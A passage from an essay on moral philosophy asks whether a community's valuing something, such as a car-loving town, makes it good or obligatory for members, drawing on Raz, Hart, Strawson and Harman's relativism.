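Lewis acknowledged two drawbacks of the theory. First, what is a value may vary from one population to another. He took "we" to mean the speaker and people relevantly like the speaker, and he had no guarantee that all human beings would end up valuing the same things. Second, the theory seems to make goodness depend too much on luck. We might have been creatures who would value seasickness and petty sleaze after imagining them fully, and it is odd to think that they would then have been good.

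Another question is why ideal conditions should matter. *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* observes that philosophers who think value depends on our responses usually count only some of our actual responses. Ordinarily we prefer an informed judgement because it is more likely to be right about something independent of it, as when we check the colour of a coat in daylight. Lewis can't give this reason, because on his theory there is nothing independent to be right about. He can say that we already trust our informed desires more than our uninformed ones. That is probably true, but it describes a further preference of ours and doesn't explain why that preference should fix what is good.

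### Values that follow from one person's standpoint

Sharon Street, another American philosopher, ties value to the individual valuer. In *Constructivism about Reasons* (2008) and later papers, she argues that a person has a reason to do something if the judgement that she has that reason would survive scrutiny by the standards of her other judgements about reasons. A person's values can therefore commit her to more than she realises. Someone who cares above all about her children's health, and learns that the fumes from her van are harming them, has a reason to change the van even if she has never thought so.

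Street's theory lets people be wrong about what they have reason to value, but only by the standards of their own values. She accepts that a perfectly consistent Caligula whose deepest aim was to make others suffer would have reason to do so. Many philosophers think this proves the theory false. Street thinks such a person would be so unlike any real human that our confident intuitions about him are unreliable.

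Suppose a resident cares about quiet, birds and her friends, and nothing in her outlook gives her a reason to love cars, however carefully she thinks it through. On this theory, the fact that everyone around her loves cars doesn't make them valuable from her standpoint. Their love of cars could still give her a reason indirectly. If her scorn would hurt a friend, her friendship gives her a reason to be polite about his convertible.

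Philosophers who agree that value depends on valuers don't all think it depends on what a community actually values. Korsgaard ties value to rational choice, Lewis to what we would value with a fuller understanding, and Street to each valuer's own standpoint. All three views still have defenders, and Jurjako (2026), in *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, replies to four critics of a related theory. But to show that cars are good because this town loves them, someone would need a theory in which the town's love helps make them good.

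### Raz on how practices bring values into being

Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law then at Oxford, argued that communities play an essential part in creating value but that their approval does not make anything good. He defended two theses in lectures at Berkeley in 2001. The special social dependence thesis is that some values exist only if social practices sustain them or once did. The general thesis is that, with some exceptions, all values depend on social practices, either because the special thesis applies to them or because they depend on values to which it applies.

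Raz's main example is opera, which came into being in an identifiable period. People had to compose operas, train singers, go to performances and argue about them. Raz claims that the excellence peculiar to a good opera came into being with the form, because knowing what opera is includes knowing what makes an opera good, such as words and music that enrich each other. It would be strange to think that Haydn, in transforming the string quartet, discovered a form of excellence that had always existed unnoticed.

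Chess, which Raz doesn't discuss in the lectures, fits the same pattern. Giving up a queen to force checkmate can be brilliant, but moving a piece of carved wood to the same spot before anyone played chess could not have been, because there was no checkmate to force.

In Raz's sense of "sustaining practice," people sustain a value when they behave roughly as they would if they were aware of it, and do so because they openly believe that what they are doing is worthwhile. They needn't understand the value. For example, villagers might ring the church bells in elaborate patterns every evening to drive off demons. No demons exist, but the villagers may have created an art of bell-ringing without knowing it.

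Raz further separates such values from the community's opinion of them. He argues that a practice is necessary for these values to exist but never sufficient. The practices that created close friendship also created new kinds of betrayal, and a society's approval doesn't settle which of its practices sustain something good and which sustain something evil or worthless. Even if people fought duels with great style and sincerely believed in the honour they were defending, we can still examine the reasons and conclude that there was nothing good in duelling.

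A practice can also create something without explaining why it is good. Opera exists because of a practice, but someone explaining why it is worth caring about would mention the way it combines music, drama and spectacle, or the intensity it gives to central human experiences, rather than ticket sales. Opera is roughly like a bridge, which wouldn't exist without its builders but is good because it carries the traffic and doesn't fall down. Birthday flowers are different, since part of the reason they are a good present is that people generally give them.

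Raz points out that participants themselves argue this way. When two opera lovers disagree about whether a work is great, each talks about the work, and neither appeals to its popularity. When the practice leaves the question open, Raz thinks rival accounts of what makes an opera good can both be correct, just as two pianists can give equally fine but very different performances of the same sonata. But some accounts are wrong, however popular they are.

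Raz exempts several things from the special thesis. Two are pure sensory pleasure, such as a pleasant taste, and the beauty of natural things like sunsets. He also exempts many values that make it possible to pursue others, such as freedom, since people can be free without anyone noticing. Finally, he exempts the value of people. No practice has to exist for a person to matter, so a village that despises a family of outsiders does not make them worthless.

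The general thesis still applies indirectly to some of these, such as freedom. The point of freedom is to let people pursue other things, many of which are socially dependent. Raz thinks that most of what gives a life meaning is socially dependent too. Being a teacher or a doctor can give a life meaning in a way that not being a murderer can't, even though not being a murderer is far more important.

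One might object that a practice only gives people access to a value that already existed. We may need a culture to teach us to appreciate mountains, but they were beautiful before anyone appreciated them. Raz agrees about mountains but thinks opera is different, because no object could have had operatic excellence until people had some idea of the form and tried to achieve it. That seems right about opera itself. Someone could still say it was always true that if anyone ever combined music and drama like this, the result would be good, and that the practice merely supplied an instance. This disagreement hardly matters to the community argument, because neither side thinks approval makes the opera good.

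### Why Raz thinks this isn't relativism

A relativist about value thinks that whether something is good depends on the standards of some group, so opera might be good in Milan and worthless in a place with no interest in it. This is separate from relativism about right and wrong. Raz holds that a value needs a practice to come into being, but once it exists it applies without restriction and can outlast the practice. The Athenian festivals that gave rise to Greek tragedy ended long ago, but the tragedies are still great. People who have never heard of them are missing something, even if nobody in their society thinks so.

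Relativism attracts people partly because it seems the only way to respect different cultures without contradiction. Raz offers another way, which relies on the fact that we usually judge things as members of a kind. A feature that makes a Byzantine church splendid might ruin a Gothic one, but each can be a good church because it is good of its kind, and not only good "for" its admirers. Similarly, one town may prize old cars restored exactly to the factory specification, while the next prizes cars that their owners have lowered, repainted and covered in chrome. Chrome that improves a car in the second town would spoil one in the first. A visitor who understood both kinds could admire the best cars in each town without contradicting herself.

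Raz published the lectures with comments from Korsgaard, Bernard Williams and Robert Pippin. Domazet (2009) reports in *On What Value, My Lord?* that Williams did not understand what it means for a value to "exist". Raz had explained how a value comes into existence, but not what it means for it to go on existing once nobody practises it. Williams used liberal political values as an example. If they arose in the eighteenth century and then applied to everything, including the past, the medieval world failed to recognise values that applied to it, which seems an absurd complaint. He thought it better to stop talking about values existing and say openly that they belong to particular histories.

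Raz replied that liberal values are specific to certain political conditions and do not apply to everyone, and he agreed that it makes no sense to argue about liberalism with King Arthur. Domazet concludes that Raz and Williams effectively agree about political values, and that relativism is the best philosophy can offer there. That seems too quick, because Raz's reply limits the circumstances in which a value applies, just as the standards for a good harbour don't apply inland, but doesn't make approval the test of whether liberal institutions are good where liberal values do apply. Still, Williams has shown that "without restriction" was too strong, and that some values apply much less widely than the value of opera does.

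Korsgaard (2003) disagrees with Raz about the ultimate source of value. *The Dependence of Value on Humanity* appeals to Kant's idea that the distinctive feature of humanity is the power to set ends, and concludes that humanity is that source. Raz accepts part of this. He thinks that values have no point without beings who can appreciate them, and that a novel destined never to be read is a kind of waste. But he thinks a value without a point is still a value. On his view the unread novel may be excellent, and any readers it had would be recognising that excellence. Korsgaard has the harder job of explaining how people could confer it.

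### Whether the town's cars are good

Raz's account makes more sense of the car-loving town than the goodness thesis does. The townspeople have spent decades restoring cars, judging each other's work and teaching their children to tell a careful restoration from a lazy one. They may well have created a new form of excellence, and an outsider who dismisses the cars as only metal could be missing something of real value. Their devotion is some evidence of that value, and better evidence if they can point out what the outsider is missing.

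If car enthusiasts were as devoted to racing past a primary school as they are to their cars, their devotion would not make the racing good. They have to show what is good about their cars by describing the cars themselves. The exception is when the goodness is a matter of convention, as when a white saloon is the proper car for a wedding because everyone there thinks so.

Raz also distinguishes respecting a valuable thing from engaging with it. A resident can agree that restoring cars is a genuine art, and be sorry to see a fine one crushed, without knowing whether she has a duty to own one.

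## Asking whether a valuable thing is required: the case of cars

Suppose the resident has now seen a few of the town's best cars with someone who knows them, and she agrees that restoring them is a real art, but she still takes the bus and doesn't own a car. If not owning one is wrong, it can't be only because cars are good, since plenty of good things are optional. Something else must then make owning one required, and philosophers have several accounts of what that might be.

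### Punishment, blame and standing to demand

In *On the Connexion Between Justice and Utility*, the last chapter of *Utilitarianism*, Mill says that we call an act wrong only if we mean that the person ought to be punished for it in some way, whether by the law, by other people's opinion or by their own conscience. A duty is something we may exact from people "as one exacts a debt". We would like people to do many other things, and admire them for doing so, while admitting that they aren't bound to.

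Mill needed this distinction because he measured all goodness by happiness, and almost anyone could add more happiness to the world than they do. *Bain's Theory of Moral Judgment and the Development of Mill's Utilitarianism* explains that Mill separated "immorality" from "simple inexpediency", which often involves merely failing to help people who have no acknowledged claim on us. So even on Mill's theory, an act can do good without being a duty.

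By Mill's test, if the resident must own a car, she deserves at least some cold looks or a bad conscience for taking the bus. Most car lovers would find that absurd. The word "ought" in Mill's test matters, because a woman brought up among enthusiasts might well feel guilty at the bus stop, and we would still have to ask whether she had anything to feel guilty about. The test doesn't specify what makes punishment fitting, so it can't settle a dispute with someone who sincerely thinks that the carless deserve contempt, though it does make clear what that person is committed to.

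The American philosopher Stephen Darwall argues in *Bipolar Obligation* that the idea of moral obligation involves being accountable to someone with the standing to make legitimate demands. In one of his examples, someone is standing on your foot. You could say that you are in pain and that pain is bad, which gives them the same kind of reason to move that they would have to stop any other pain. Or you could tell them to get off because you are entitled to demand it. Only the second kind of reason comes with an obligation. In the 3:AM interview *From the Second Person*, he calls the link between obligation and accountability a conceptual truth, meaning that it follows from what the words mean.

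Darwall grounds obligations in what people can legitimately demand of one another. R. J. Wallace and Ariel Zylberman each defend a rival view that, as *Moral Obligation* (2022) explains, ties obligations to claims other people have against us. The two views give much the same result about cars. Nobody seems able to demand that the resident buy one, and she doesn't seem to violate anyone's claim if she doesn't. Her friends can recommend a car, tease her, or offer to lend her theirs. Even the town as a whole doesn't seem to gain a claim on her savings by loving cars, just as her neighbours' love of her singing doesn't entitle them to a song.

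### Personal ideals and shared demands

P. F. Strawson thought that two of his papers contained everything he had to say about ethics, according to De Mesel and Cuypers (2024), in *Strawson's Account of Morality and Its Implications for Central Themes*. One of them, *Social Morality and Individual Ideal* (1961), explains why admiring a way of life is so different from demanding it. Strawson observes that people form conflicting pictures of ideal lives, such as a life of contemplation and retreat or one of action and power, and that the same person can find both attractive in a single week. Nobody could live by all of these ideals, but someone can live by one and be glad that other people live by others. Strawson found it intolerable to suppose that the ideal life is the same for everyone.

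For Strawson, morality starts from demands that a society makes on people because they belong to it or hold some position in it, such as parent or soldier. Every society needs some such demands, since people can't live together or pursue any ideal unless they can count on one another. He adds a condition of reciprocity, under which a demand on me is moral only if it belongs to a system that also makes demands on others in my interest. If a dominant group imposes rules that protect none of my interests, I may have to comply, but I am scarcely under a moral obligation to.

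Love of cars looks like one of Strawson's ideals. A car culture does depend on some shared demands, because it wouldn't last long if people stole each other's cars, drove drunk or refused to pay mechanics. The resident has to respect those demands even if cars bore her, and they protect her too. But the culture can flourish without her owning a car. Strawson recognised that enthusiasts sometimes try to turn an ideal into a common morality, for example when a state sets out to make everyone live by military honour or religious devotion. He expected this to cause strain because human ideals naturally differ.

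J. O. Urmson's heroes also show that we can admire an act without demanding it. Besides the soldier who falls on a grenade, he described a doctor who volunteers to work in a city struck by plague. We praise the doctor, but we couldn't reproach colleagues who stayed at home. *Saints and Heroes* (1982), a reply that borrows Urmson's title, disputes that there is a separate category of acts that are admirable but not required. Luther and Calvin also rejected this category. If these critics are right, people must always do what is morally best. But this doesn't help the argument about cars, because buying a car is very unlikely to be the morally best use of the resident's savings. On this view, she should probably give the money to a hospital.

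### Strong reasons that don't require anything

In *Requiring and justifying*, Gert (2003) distinguishes a reason's justifying strength, which is how well it can make an act permissible, from its requiring strength, which is how well it can make the alternatives impermissible. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of *Brute Rationality*, the book in which Gert developed the idea, his essential point is that a justification, however strong, never makes an act required by itself. Gert was writing about what is rational, but other philosophers have applied the distinction to morality. Applied to cars, it means that a town's love of them could give people a stronger and stronger justification for owning one without ever obliging them to.

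The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* gives the example of spending money on a restaurant meal when the same money would feed five hungry children. Many people think your enjoyment is enough to make eating out permissible. But it would be strange to say you were *required* to eat out, even if the money could feed only one child. So enjoyment has a good deal of justifying strength but very little requiring strength.

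Write J for justifying strength and R for requiring strength. In a simple version of the view, where the resident can either own a car or take the bus:

- Owning a car is permissible if J(car) is at least as great as R(bus).
- Taking the bus is permissible if J(bus) is at least as great as R(car).
- Owning a car is required if it is permissible and taking the bus isn't.

The condition for taking the bus does not include J(car), so the cars' beauty, their history and the pleasure they give could all add to J(car) without making the bus any less permissible. If R(car) is zero, the resident needs no justification for taking the bus.

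In *A Reason Itself Neither Requires nor Permits*, Selim Berker doubts that reasons have two kinds of strength and argues that the usual definitions of the two fail. Other philosophers keep a single strength and say that the reasons on each side are often "on a par", meaning roughly but not exactly equal, so that a small improvement to one side doesn't settle the choice. All of these philosophers are trying to explain why we often have a choice and still have it when one option gets a little better. For example, someone who may turn down a car may also turn it down when the dealer adds a better radio. The dispute therefore doesn't change the case of the resident, unless someone can show that a community's love has requiring strength in particular.

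### Habits and rules

Whether a town *treats* car ownership as a duty is a question of fact. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained how to answer it by comparing people who go to the cinema on Saturday nights with a group in which men must bare their heads in church. Both groups behave in a regular way, but only the churchgoers have a rule. They criticise a man who keeps his hat on, and nearly everybody, usually including him, regards the criticism as justified. At least some of them also see baring the head as a standard for the whole group, an attitude Hart called the internal aspect of a rule. Chess players have it too, because they move the queen in a certain way and also have views about how everybody else should move it.

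A rule that people are criticised for breaking is a social norm. Without the criticism there is only a habit, however widespread. We could find out which a town has by watching what happens when someone sells her car and doesn't replace it. If the neighbours ask how she manages the shopping, they are just curious, but if they tell her she has let the street down and she apologises, there is probably a norm.

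Criticism doesn't always show that a group has a social rule, though. Critics of Hart have used cases like this one: people scold a friend who steps into a busy road without looking, and the friend usually admits that they are right. It would be odd to conclude that they have a social rule about crossing roads, since everyone can see the danger. "You can't live out there without a car" is usually a remark of this kind.

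Even a real rule doesn't always impose an obligation. Hart's examples are the rules of etiquette and grammar. We correct people who say "you was", but we don't think they have neglected a duty. People speak of obligations when they insist on a rule and put serious pressure on anyone who breaks it, usually because they think it is necessary to social life or to some highly prized part of it. They also recognise that following it may mean giving up something they want. A town could come to treat car ownership in this way. Its residents would then have a social obligation to own cars, though, as with the duellists' code, not necessarily a moral one.

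### The counterexample

The principle "whatever a community values is required of its members" is the members thesis in its most general form. For it to say anything definite about cars, we have to put in an act, and the usual one is owning. The argument against it is then short:

1. If a community values a kind of thing, each member must own one. (This is the principle under test.)
2. The town values cars.
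3. The bus rider is a member of the town.
4. So the bus rider must own a car.
5. But it isn't true that the bus rider must own a car.
6. So the principle is false.

The principle is universal, so one case where its conditions hold but its conclusion fails refutes it. We stipulate lines 2 and 3, and we can imagine the most careful survey possible to support them. Whether the case of cars refutes the principle therefore depends on line 5.

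We have reasons for line 5 that don't depend on first rejecting the principle, so a defender can't fairly complain that it assumes what the argument is supposed to prove. Line 5 does deny something that the principle implies, but so does every counterexample. The bus rider harms nobody and breaks no promise by not owning a car. No one has the standing to demand that she buy one, and nobody thinks she deserves even mild punishment. If someone still insists that she has a duty, they have to give up either the principle or many ordinary judgements about blame. Giving up the principle is much easier, because hardly anyone believes it once they see it written down.

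A subtler reply is that she has a very weak pro tanto obligation to own a car, which her preference for the bus outweighs. But an outweighed obligation usually still calls for something, such as regret or amends. W. D. Ross thought that someone who breaks a promise in order to help accident victims should feel some compunction and try to make it up to the friend left waiting. The bus rider has nothing to make up to anyone, even if she takes the bus only because she likes looking out of the window.

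### What the figures on cars show

The United States is an obvious example of a real culture that loves cars. In 2023, 92 per cent of households had at least one vehicle available, according to census estimates in Pew Research Center's *1 in 10 Americans rarely or never drive a car*. Pew's *A Car is a Necessity* reports that in 2010, 86 per cent of Americans called a car a necessity rather than a luxury they could live without. That share was down from 91 per cent in Pew's *Necessary Cars* (2008), and it was the lowest since pollsters first asked the question in 1973, according to Sightline's *Cars* (2011). In a March 2026 survey of 2,150 middle-income Americans, 79 per cent said they rely on a vehicle, according to Axios' *Affordability is reshaping consumers' car choices, survey finds* (2026).

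The surveys use "necessity" to mean something that people can't easily manage without, so none of these numbers measures duty. Hart illustrates the difference with a man who hands over his wallet at gunpoint. The man *was obliged* to hand it over, but nobody would say that he *had an obligation* to. Similarly, a nurse who works nights in a suburb with no buses has to have a car to keep her job, but she wouldn't be wronging anybody if she found a way to do without one.

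A moral duty to own a car would also put many households in the wrong. Pew reports that 36 per cent of households in Washington, D.C., have no vehicle, compared with fewer than 5 per cent in Idaho and Montana. It would be surprising if more than a third of Washington's households were failing in a duty that nearly everyone in Montana fulfils. Many people without cars are poor. In the same Pew analysis, 19 per cent of adults in lower-income households seldom or never drive, against 3 per cent in upper-income households. A defender of the duty could excuse people who can't afford a car, but a well-paid lawyer in New York City, where only a quarter of workers drive to their jobs, can afford one and doesn't need an excuse for taking the subway.

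### Valuing a thing doesn't settle what to do about it

A community often values objects, such as cars or oak trees, but a requirement is always a requirement to do something. If a town loves cars, its people might be required to own one, admire them, pay to preserve the rarest, teach children to repair them, or avoid scratching them. The defender of the principle picks owning, but the fact that people value cars supports owning no more than it supports the others.

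Owning a valued thing may be impossible. If a town is proudest of the last surviving bus from its old factory, its ten thousand residents can't each own it. People can also sometimes benefit from a thing without owning it. In Verasight's 2025 survey of 1,000 American adults, *Nearly all Americans have household car access*, 86 per cent lived in a household that owned a car and another 6 per cent had access to one that their household didn't own. If there were a duty to have a car, we would need to know whether that access fulfilled it.

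The most plausible requirement on the list is the one not to damage the cars. Joseph Raz's distinction between respecting a valuable thing and engaging with it helps to explain why. Everybody can refrain from damaging every car, painting and garden in town at once, with almost no effort, but nobody can engage with everything. If the town values twenty activities that each take five hours a week, a resident who had to take part in them all would need a hundred hours a week. Hart notes that moral obligations are characteristically within the capacity of any normal adult. A defender could say that most of the twenty obligations are outweighed on any given day, but then every resident would always be failing to act on most of the town's values, and would have something to regret every day.

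### Four replies

However much more the town loved cars, it still wouldn't seem wrong of the bus rider not to own one. If residents wept when a car went to the scrapyard, and convoys of old saloons followed every coffin, some things that she ought to do would change. It would be crueller than before to sneer at the convoy, and worse to dent a car that someone's late father restored. But if not owning a car begins to seem wrong, that is probably because we have started to imagine people *demanding* that she own one, which is different from loving cars more.

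One objection is that the American figures are irrelevant, because people value cars only as transport and the principle covers only things a community values for their own sake. This has some support. Human Transit's *Many Americans Are Open to Car-Free Living* reports a survey by Nicole Corcoran and others in which 18 per cent of urban and suburban car owners had a definite interest in living without a car and another 40 per cent were open to it. Those owners may well care more about getting to work than about cars. But the counterexample doesn't depend on Americans, because the imagined town loves its cars for their own sake and would keep them even if it had a perfect tram.

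Limiting the principle in this way also makes it less plausible, because some of the best cases for a duty to own something involve things that people value only for their use. In a remote valley with no ambulance, where neighbours take turns driving the sick to hospital, a household that could easily keep a car might be wrong not to. Its duty would come from the needs of sick people, and would be just as strong if everyone in the valley thought cars were ugly.

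*People value everyone owning a car.* Here it is clear which act the valuing calls for, because people value the act itself. But the principle also becomes more intrusive. A town might love the idea of everyone learning the accordion, or of every adult being married. Single people in that town would disappoint their neighbours, and might have some reason to be tactful about it, but wanting others to live a certain way doesn't by itself give anyone the standing to insist on it. Strawson's remark about ideals applies here too, since an ideal doesn't become a demand just because its admirers would like others to share it.

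Universal participation does matter in some cases. Suppose a village turns off every light on one night in August to look at the stars. One floodlight would spoil the sky for everyone, so a person who leaves theirs on for almost no benefit to themselves seems to act badly. A household without a car, by contrast, doesn't spoil anyone's drive and probably leaves the road a little clearer.

In some places, people may already treat owning a car as something like a duty. Streetsblog's *How Car Ownership Is Keeping Americans From Financial Stability* (2024) quotes Ricardo Rodriguez, a data journalist, who says that Americans see cars as a sign of success and feel pressure to own one whatever their means. In the survey he worked on, nearly 17 per cent of respondents had taken a second job specifically to pay for their vehicle. That is a heavy burden, but fear of looking poor isn't the same as accepting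 a rule. To apply Hart's test, we would need to know whether people regard someone without a car as at fault.

Suppose they do. The town then has a social norm, and the defender has changed the principle. It no longer says that what a community values is required, but that what a community *treats as required* is required. The bus rider can agree that her neighbours blame her and deny that they have any good reason to. (Some moral relativists think that a group's moral code really does bind its members, even though its tastes don't, and their view needs separate arguments.)

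### Opera, football and honesty

The same test works on other things that communities value. In a city that loves its opera house, a resident who never goes may be missing something wonderful, but she does no wrong. If she does go, she ought not to talk through the performance, because that would spoil it for others. Football can seem a harder case. Suppose a gifted young striker in a town that loves its football team gives up the game to study botany. If he hasn't signed a contract or promised to play, it's difficult to find anyone he has wronged, though people will tell him that he is wasting his talent and letting everyone down, and he might even feel that they are right.

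Communities value honesty, and their members must not cheat each other, but this requirement doesn't depend on the valuing. In a port where people admired a clever swindle and laughed at the victims, it would still be wrong to sell a traveller a boat with a hidden hole in it. Opera, by contrast, is optional whether or not people value it. So a community's valuing something is neither necessary nor sufficient to make it required.

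Honesty differs from opera because dishonesty harms people. The traveller has lost his money, and perhaps his life, because he trusted what he heard, so he has an obvious complaint and is entitled to demand an apology. Strawson argues that the interest in not being deceived is so basic that almost any moral system we can conceive of includes some form of honesty. Hart similarly counts some honesty, along with limits on violence, among the rules without which a group of people living close together could hardly last. Neither claim would be true of opera. It is also much clearer what valuing honesty would involve, because honesty is a way of acting.

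This doesn't make everything about honesty compulsory. Someone may admire complete candour and tell friends exactly what she thinks of their poems, but that is a personal ideal, and people who keep quiet do no wrong. Local practice also affects what counts as deceiving someone. A poker player who bluffs doesn't cheat, because everyone at the table expects bluffing. So a community can help settle what honesty involves in a particular setting, even though its approval of honesty isn't what makes cheating wrong.

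### When a valued practice is itself wrong

Some philosophers think the bus rider is doing better than her neighbours, not just doing nothing wrong. Duits (2024), in *Is Driving Fossil-Fuelled Cars Immoral?*, argues that much non-essential driving is morally questionable. His first example is a driver who keeps the engine running outside a primary school. Few people would defend this, because the fumes harm the children's lungs. But a moving car also produces fumes, and it adds a risk of killing someone, so a journey needs a justification too. Duits thinks comfort and convenience can't justify it, because no amount of mere comfort for one person outweighs harm to others. He imagines a man who revs his Ferrari at the school gates because he loves the sound. However much the man loves it, he isn't morally obliged to rev the engine, and Duits doubts that his love is a moral reason at all.

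The claim about comfort is probably too strong. A family that drives to the beach puts other people at slight risk, and most people seem willing to accept such risks in return for taking similar trips themselves. Duits considers this reply but finds a consensus hard to imagine, since one person's greatest joy may be driving through the city at night while another would gladly give up driving to clear the streets. His argument about cumulative harm is stronger. Each parent's school run may look justified on its own, but millions of them together help damage the climate. Electric cars avoid the exhaust fumes but still endanger pedestrians.

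If Duits is right about even a few kinds of driving, the members thesis has a further problem. A town might love exactly those kinds, and the thesis would then imply that its residents must do something wrong. The defender can answer that the love creates a pro tanto obligation which the harm outweighs. But if a town loves bear-baiting, this answer implies that a woman who refuses to go has failed to meet a real, though outweighed, obligation to watch dogs attack a chained bear. It is much more natural to say that the town's love of bear-baiting never gave her an obligation to go.

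Many drivers have misgivings about driving. Broadstock, Collins and colleagues (2020), in *Taking the Moral High Ground?*, used a 2006 postal survey that asked households in Glasgow and Edinburgh whether they agreed with the statement "I feel morally obliged to reduce my car use". Of the 281 people who replied, 41 per cent agreed, 22 per cent disagreed and the rest were neutral. Among drivers, 45 per cent agreed. People who drove more were more likely to feel obliged, while those who had higher incomes or lived further from the city centre were less likely to. The data are old and only about one household in nine replied, so the percentages may not hold for Scotland as a whole, let alone elsewhere.

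The survey shows that people can own cars, drive them every week and still think they ought to drive less. It doesn't show that they are right, because neither a feeling of obligation nor a love of cars proves a duty. Hart describes a hardened swindler who leaves without paying his rent and feels no pressure to pay, although he owes it. Similarly, whether drivers ought to drive less depends on what their driving does to other people, so even those who have never felt guilty may have a duty to drive less.

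## Narrowing the claim to a community's moral code

In the car-loving town nobody blames the bus rider, but people do blame a mechanic who charges for repairs he never made. Someone who wants to save the community argument can build on this difference. Perhaps loving a thing creates no duties, and only a group's moral code does, meaning the rules about right and wrong that its members accept. The argument would then run:

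1. Our community's moral code requires X.
2. Each member of a community must do what its moral code requires.
3. So you, as a member, must do X.

The narrower claim handles the easy cases well. It no longer counts cars, opera and football as morally required, because the town has no moral rule about taking part in them, but it still counts fair dealing. Many people seem to mean something like this when they say that right and wrong depend on your culture.

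The middle line is a form of moral relativism, which goes beyond the claim that customs affect what people ought to do. The philosopher Gilbert Harman (1978), in *What is Moral Relativism?*, compares drivers in England, who ought to keep left, with drivers in France, who ought to keep right. One principle explains both duties, that people ought to drive on the side that law and custom have settled on. A relativist thinks that some moral differences have no such shared principle. Suppose one society's code permits white lies and another's forbids every lie. On this view, a member of the first may tell a white lie, a member of the second may not, and no deeper rule that applies to both explains why.

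### Sumner and Benedict

In *Folkways* (1906), the American sociologist William Graham Sumner gave an early account of how a group's habits become its morality. He thought groups settle by trial and error on customary ways of getting food, marrying or treating strangers. In his account, a custom becomes one of the group's *mores* once people believe that it is right and that the group's welfare depends on it. Sumner thought the mores could make anything right.

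In *Anthropology and the Abnormal* (1934), the anthropologist Ruth Benedict compared what different societies regard as normal. She reported that among the Kwakiutl of Canada's Pacific coast, a war party could set out after a death in a chief's family to kill strangers who had nothing to do with it, and the killers came home content. She concluded that morality is "a convenient term for socially approved habits".

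Sumner and Benedict collected evidence about what people approve of. Someone could accept every detail of Benedict's report and still think that the killings were wrong, so an argument is needed to connect the evidence with the conclusion. A 1947 statement by the American Anthropological Association needs such an argument too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism*, the association declared, during the United Nations debate on human rights, that moral values are relative to cultures and that nobody can show one culture's values to be better than another's. Fieldwork can support the claim that cultures have different values, but it can't by itself support the claim that none are better.

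### The argument from moral differences

The usual argument for relativism is that it explains these differences well. Suikkanen's *Subjectivism, Relativism and Contextualism* retells the Greek historian Herodotus's story about the Persian king Darius, who was amazed to find that Greeks burned their dead fathers while a people called the Callatians ate theirs. If there is one true morality, some societies must have got it wrong, and many people find it smug to assume that their own got it right. A relativist doesn't have to assume this, and she doesn't need any moral facts beyond people's attitudes, which everyone already agrees exist.

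The story of Darius is a poor example of a deep difference, though, because the Greeks and the Callatians were both trying to honour their fathers. Shelly Kagan argues in *Relativism* that many of the differences anthropologists report, such as those in marriage customs and signs of respect, may be superficial in this way. He also argues that we know much less than people suppose about whether societies disagree on fundamental principles. Some differences may go deeper, such as the one the philosopher David Wong describes between moralities centred on the good of the community and those centred on individual rights. But even deep disagreement doesn't establish relativism. Societies have disagreed about whether the earth is flat, but that doesn't mean its shape varies from place to place. Religion, historical accident and the interests of powerful people could easily produce different moral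 codes even if only one code were correct.

A relativist might answer that morality, unlike the earth's shape, comes from human attitudes. Kagan grants this for the sake of argument. He replies that although the attitudes of a society's members settle which code the society *accepts*, it doesn't follow that they settle which code is *valid* for those members. That could depend on the attitudes of all human beings, or on the attitudes the members would have if they were well informed. So the relativist still has to explain why a group's accepting a code should give its members duties. Harman, Jesse Prinz, David Copp and David Velleman have each tried to explain this.

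### Harman's implicit agreement

In 1975 Harman proposed that morality arises when people reach an implicit agreement about how to treat one another. Two flatmates might never discuss the washing-up, for example, yet after a month each washes her own plates and expects the other to do the same. Harman thought that societies have reached similar agreements about lying, violence and property.

Harman's argument was about what he called inner judgements, such as "she ought to return the money" or "it was wrong of him to lie". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, for Harman, such a judgement implies that the person has motivating reasons to do the thing, and people are likely to have such reasons only if they have entered into an agreement with others. In *Relativism Truth and Testing*, he tests people's intuitions with a story about invulnerable Martians who do not care about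 human beings and have no reason not to harm us. Harman thinks we can call an invasion by them terrible, but that it is odd to say the Martians ought not to do it, as if they had agreed to something.

Harman also used his theory to explain why most people think it is worse to harm someone than to fail to help. Rich and poor people all gain from a rule against harm, but a strong rule about helping would mostly benefit the poor and the weak, so the rich and the strong would hold out for a weaker one. An implicit bargain between them would therefore contain a firm rule against harm and a modest one about help, which is roughly what we find. This neatly explains why people hold the belief. But if the duty to help is weak only because the rich had more bargaining power, that seems to be a reason to doubt the belief.

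In his 1978 paper, Harman defended relativism with two assumptions. The more important is that a moral demand applies to a person only if she accepts it, or fails to accept it only because she is ignorant of the facts, has not thought something through, or has some mental defect such as irrationality. By accepting a demand, Harman means intending to act on it. His second assumption is that well-informed, rational people can accept different demands without sharing a more basic demand that explains the difference. His example is the Hopi, a Native American people whose ethics the philosopher Richard Brandt had studied. Typical middle-class Americans accept a strong demand not to cause animals needless suffering, but the Hopi whom Brandt described did not, and Harman saw no sign that ignorance or confusion was the reason.

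One objection is that something must explain why a demand applies to the Americans but not to the Hopi. If the explanation is that everyone must live by the demands they accept, there is a universal moral rule. The middle line of the community argument looks like such a rule too. Harman replies that the demand applies to the Americans because it is rational for them to accept it, given everything else they accept, while it is not rational for the Hopi to do so. Perhaps everyone ought to be rational, but that isn't a moral demand.

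The reply removes the contradiction, but it also makes Harman's theory less useful to someone who says "our code requires it, so you must". On his theory, a demand applies to a resident because she accepts it, or would if she thought clearly. Living among people who accept it isn't enough. He thinks some professional criminals in the United States are well informed, rational and not subject to the demand not to kill. A town could appeal to its code against a mechanic who accepts the rule about honest bills and breaks it anyway, but not against a thoroughgoing dissenter, and such arguments are often meant to persuade dissenters. Many readers will also be more certain that the professional killer ought not to kill than they are of any theory about when demands apply.

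### Prinz's sentiments and Copp's rational society

In *The Emotional Construction of Morals*, Jesse Prinz (2007) bases morality on emotions. He defines a moral sentiment as a lasting disposition to feel certain emotions about a kind of act, such as anger or disgust when other people do it and guilt or shame when we do it ourselves. On his view, an act is wrong relative to people who have a sentiment of disapproval towards it. Because people acquire most of these sentiments from their upbringing, and different cultures instil different ones, what is wrong varies between cultures.

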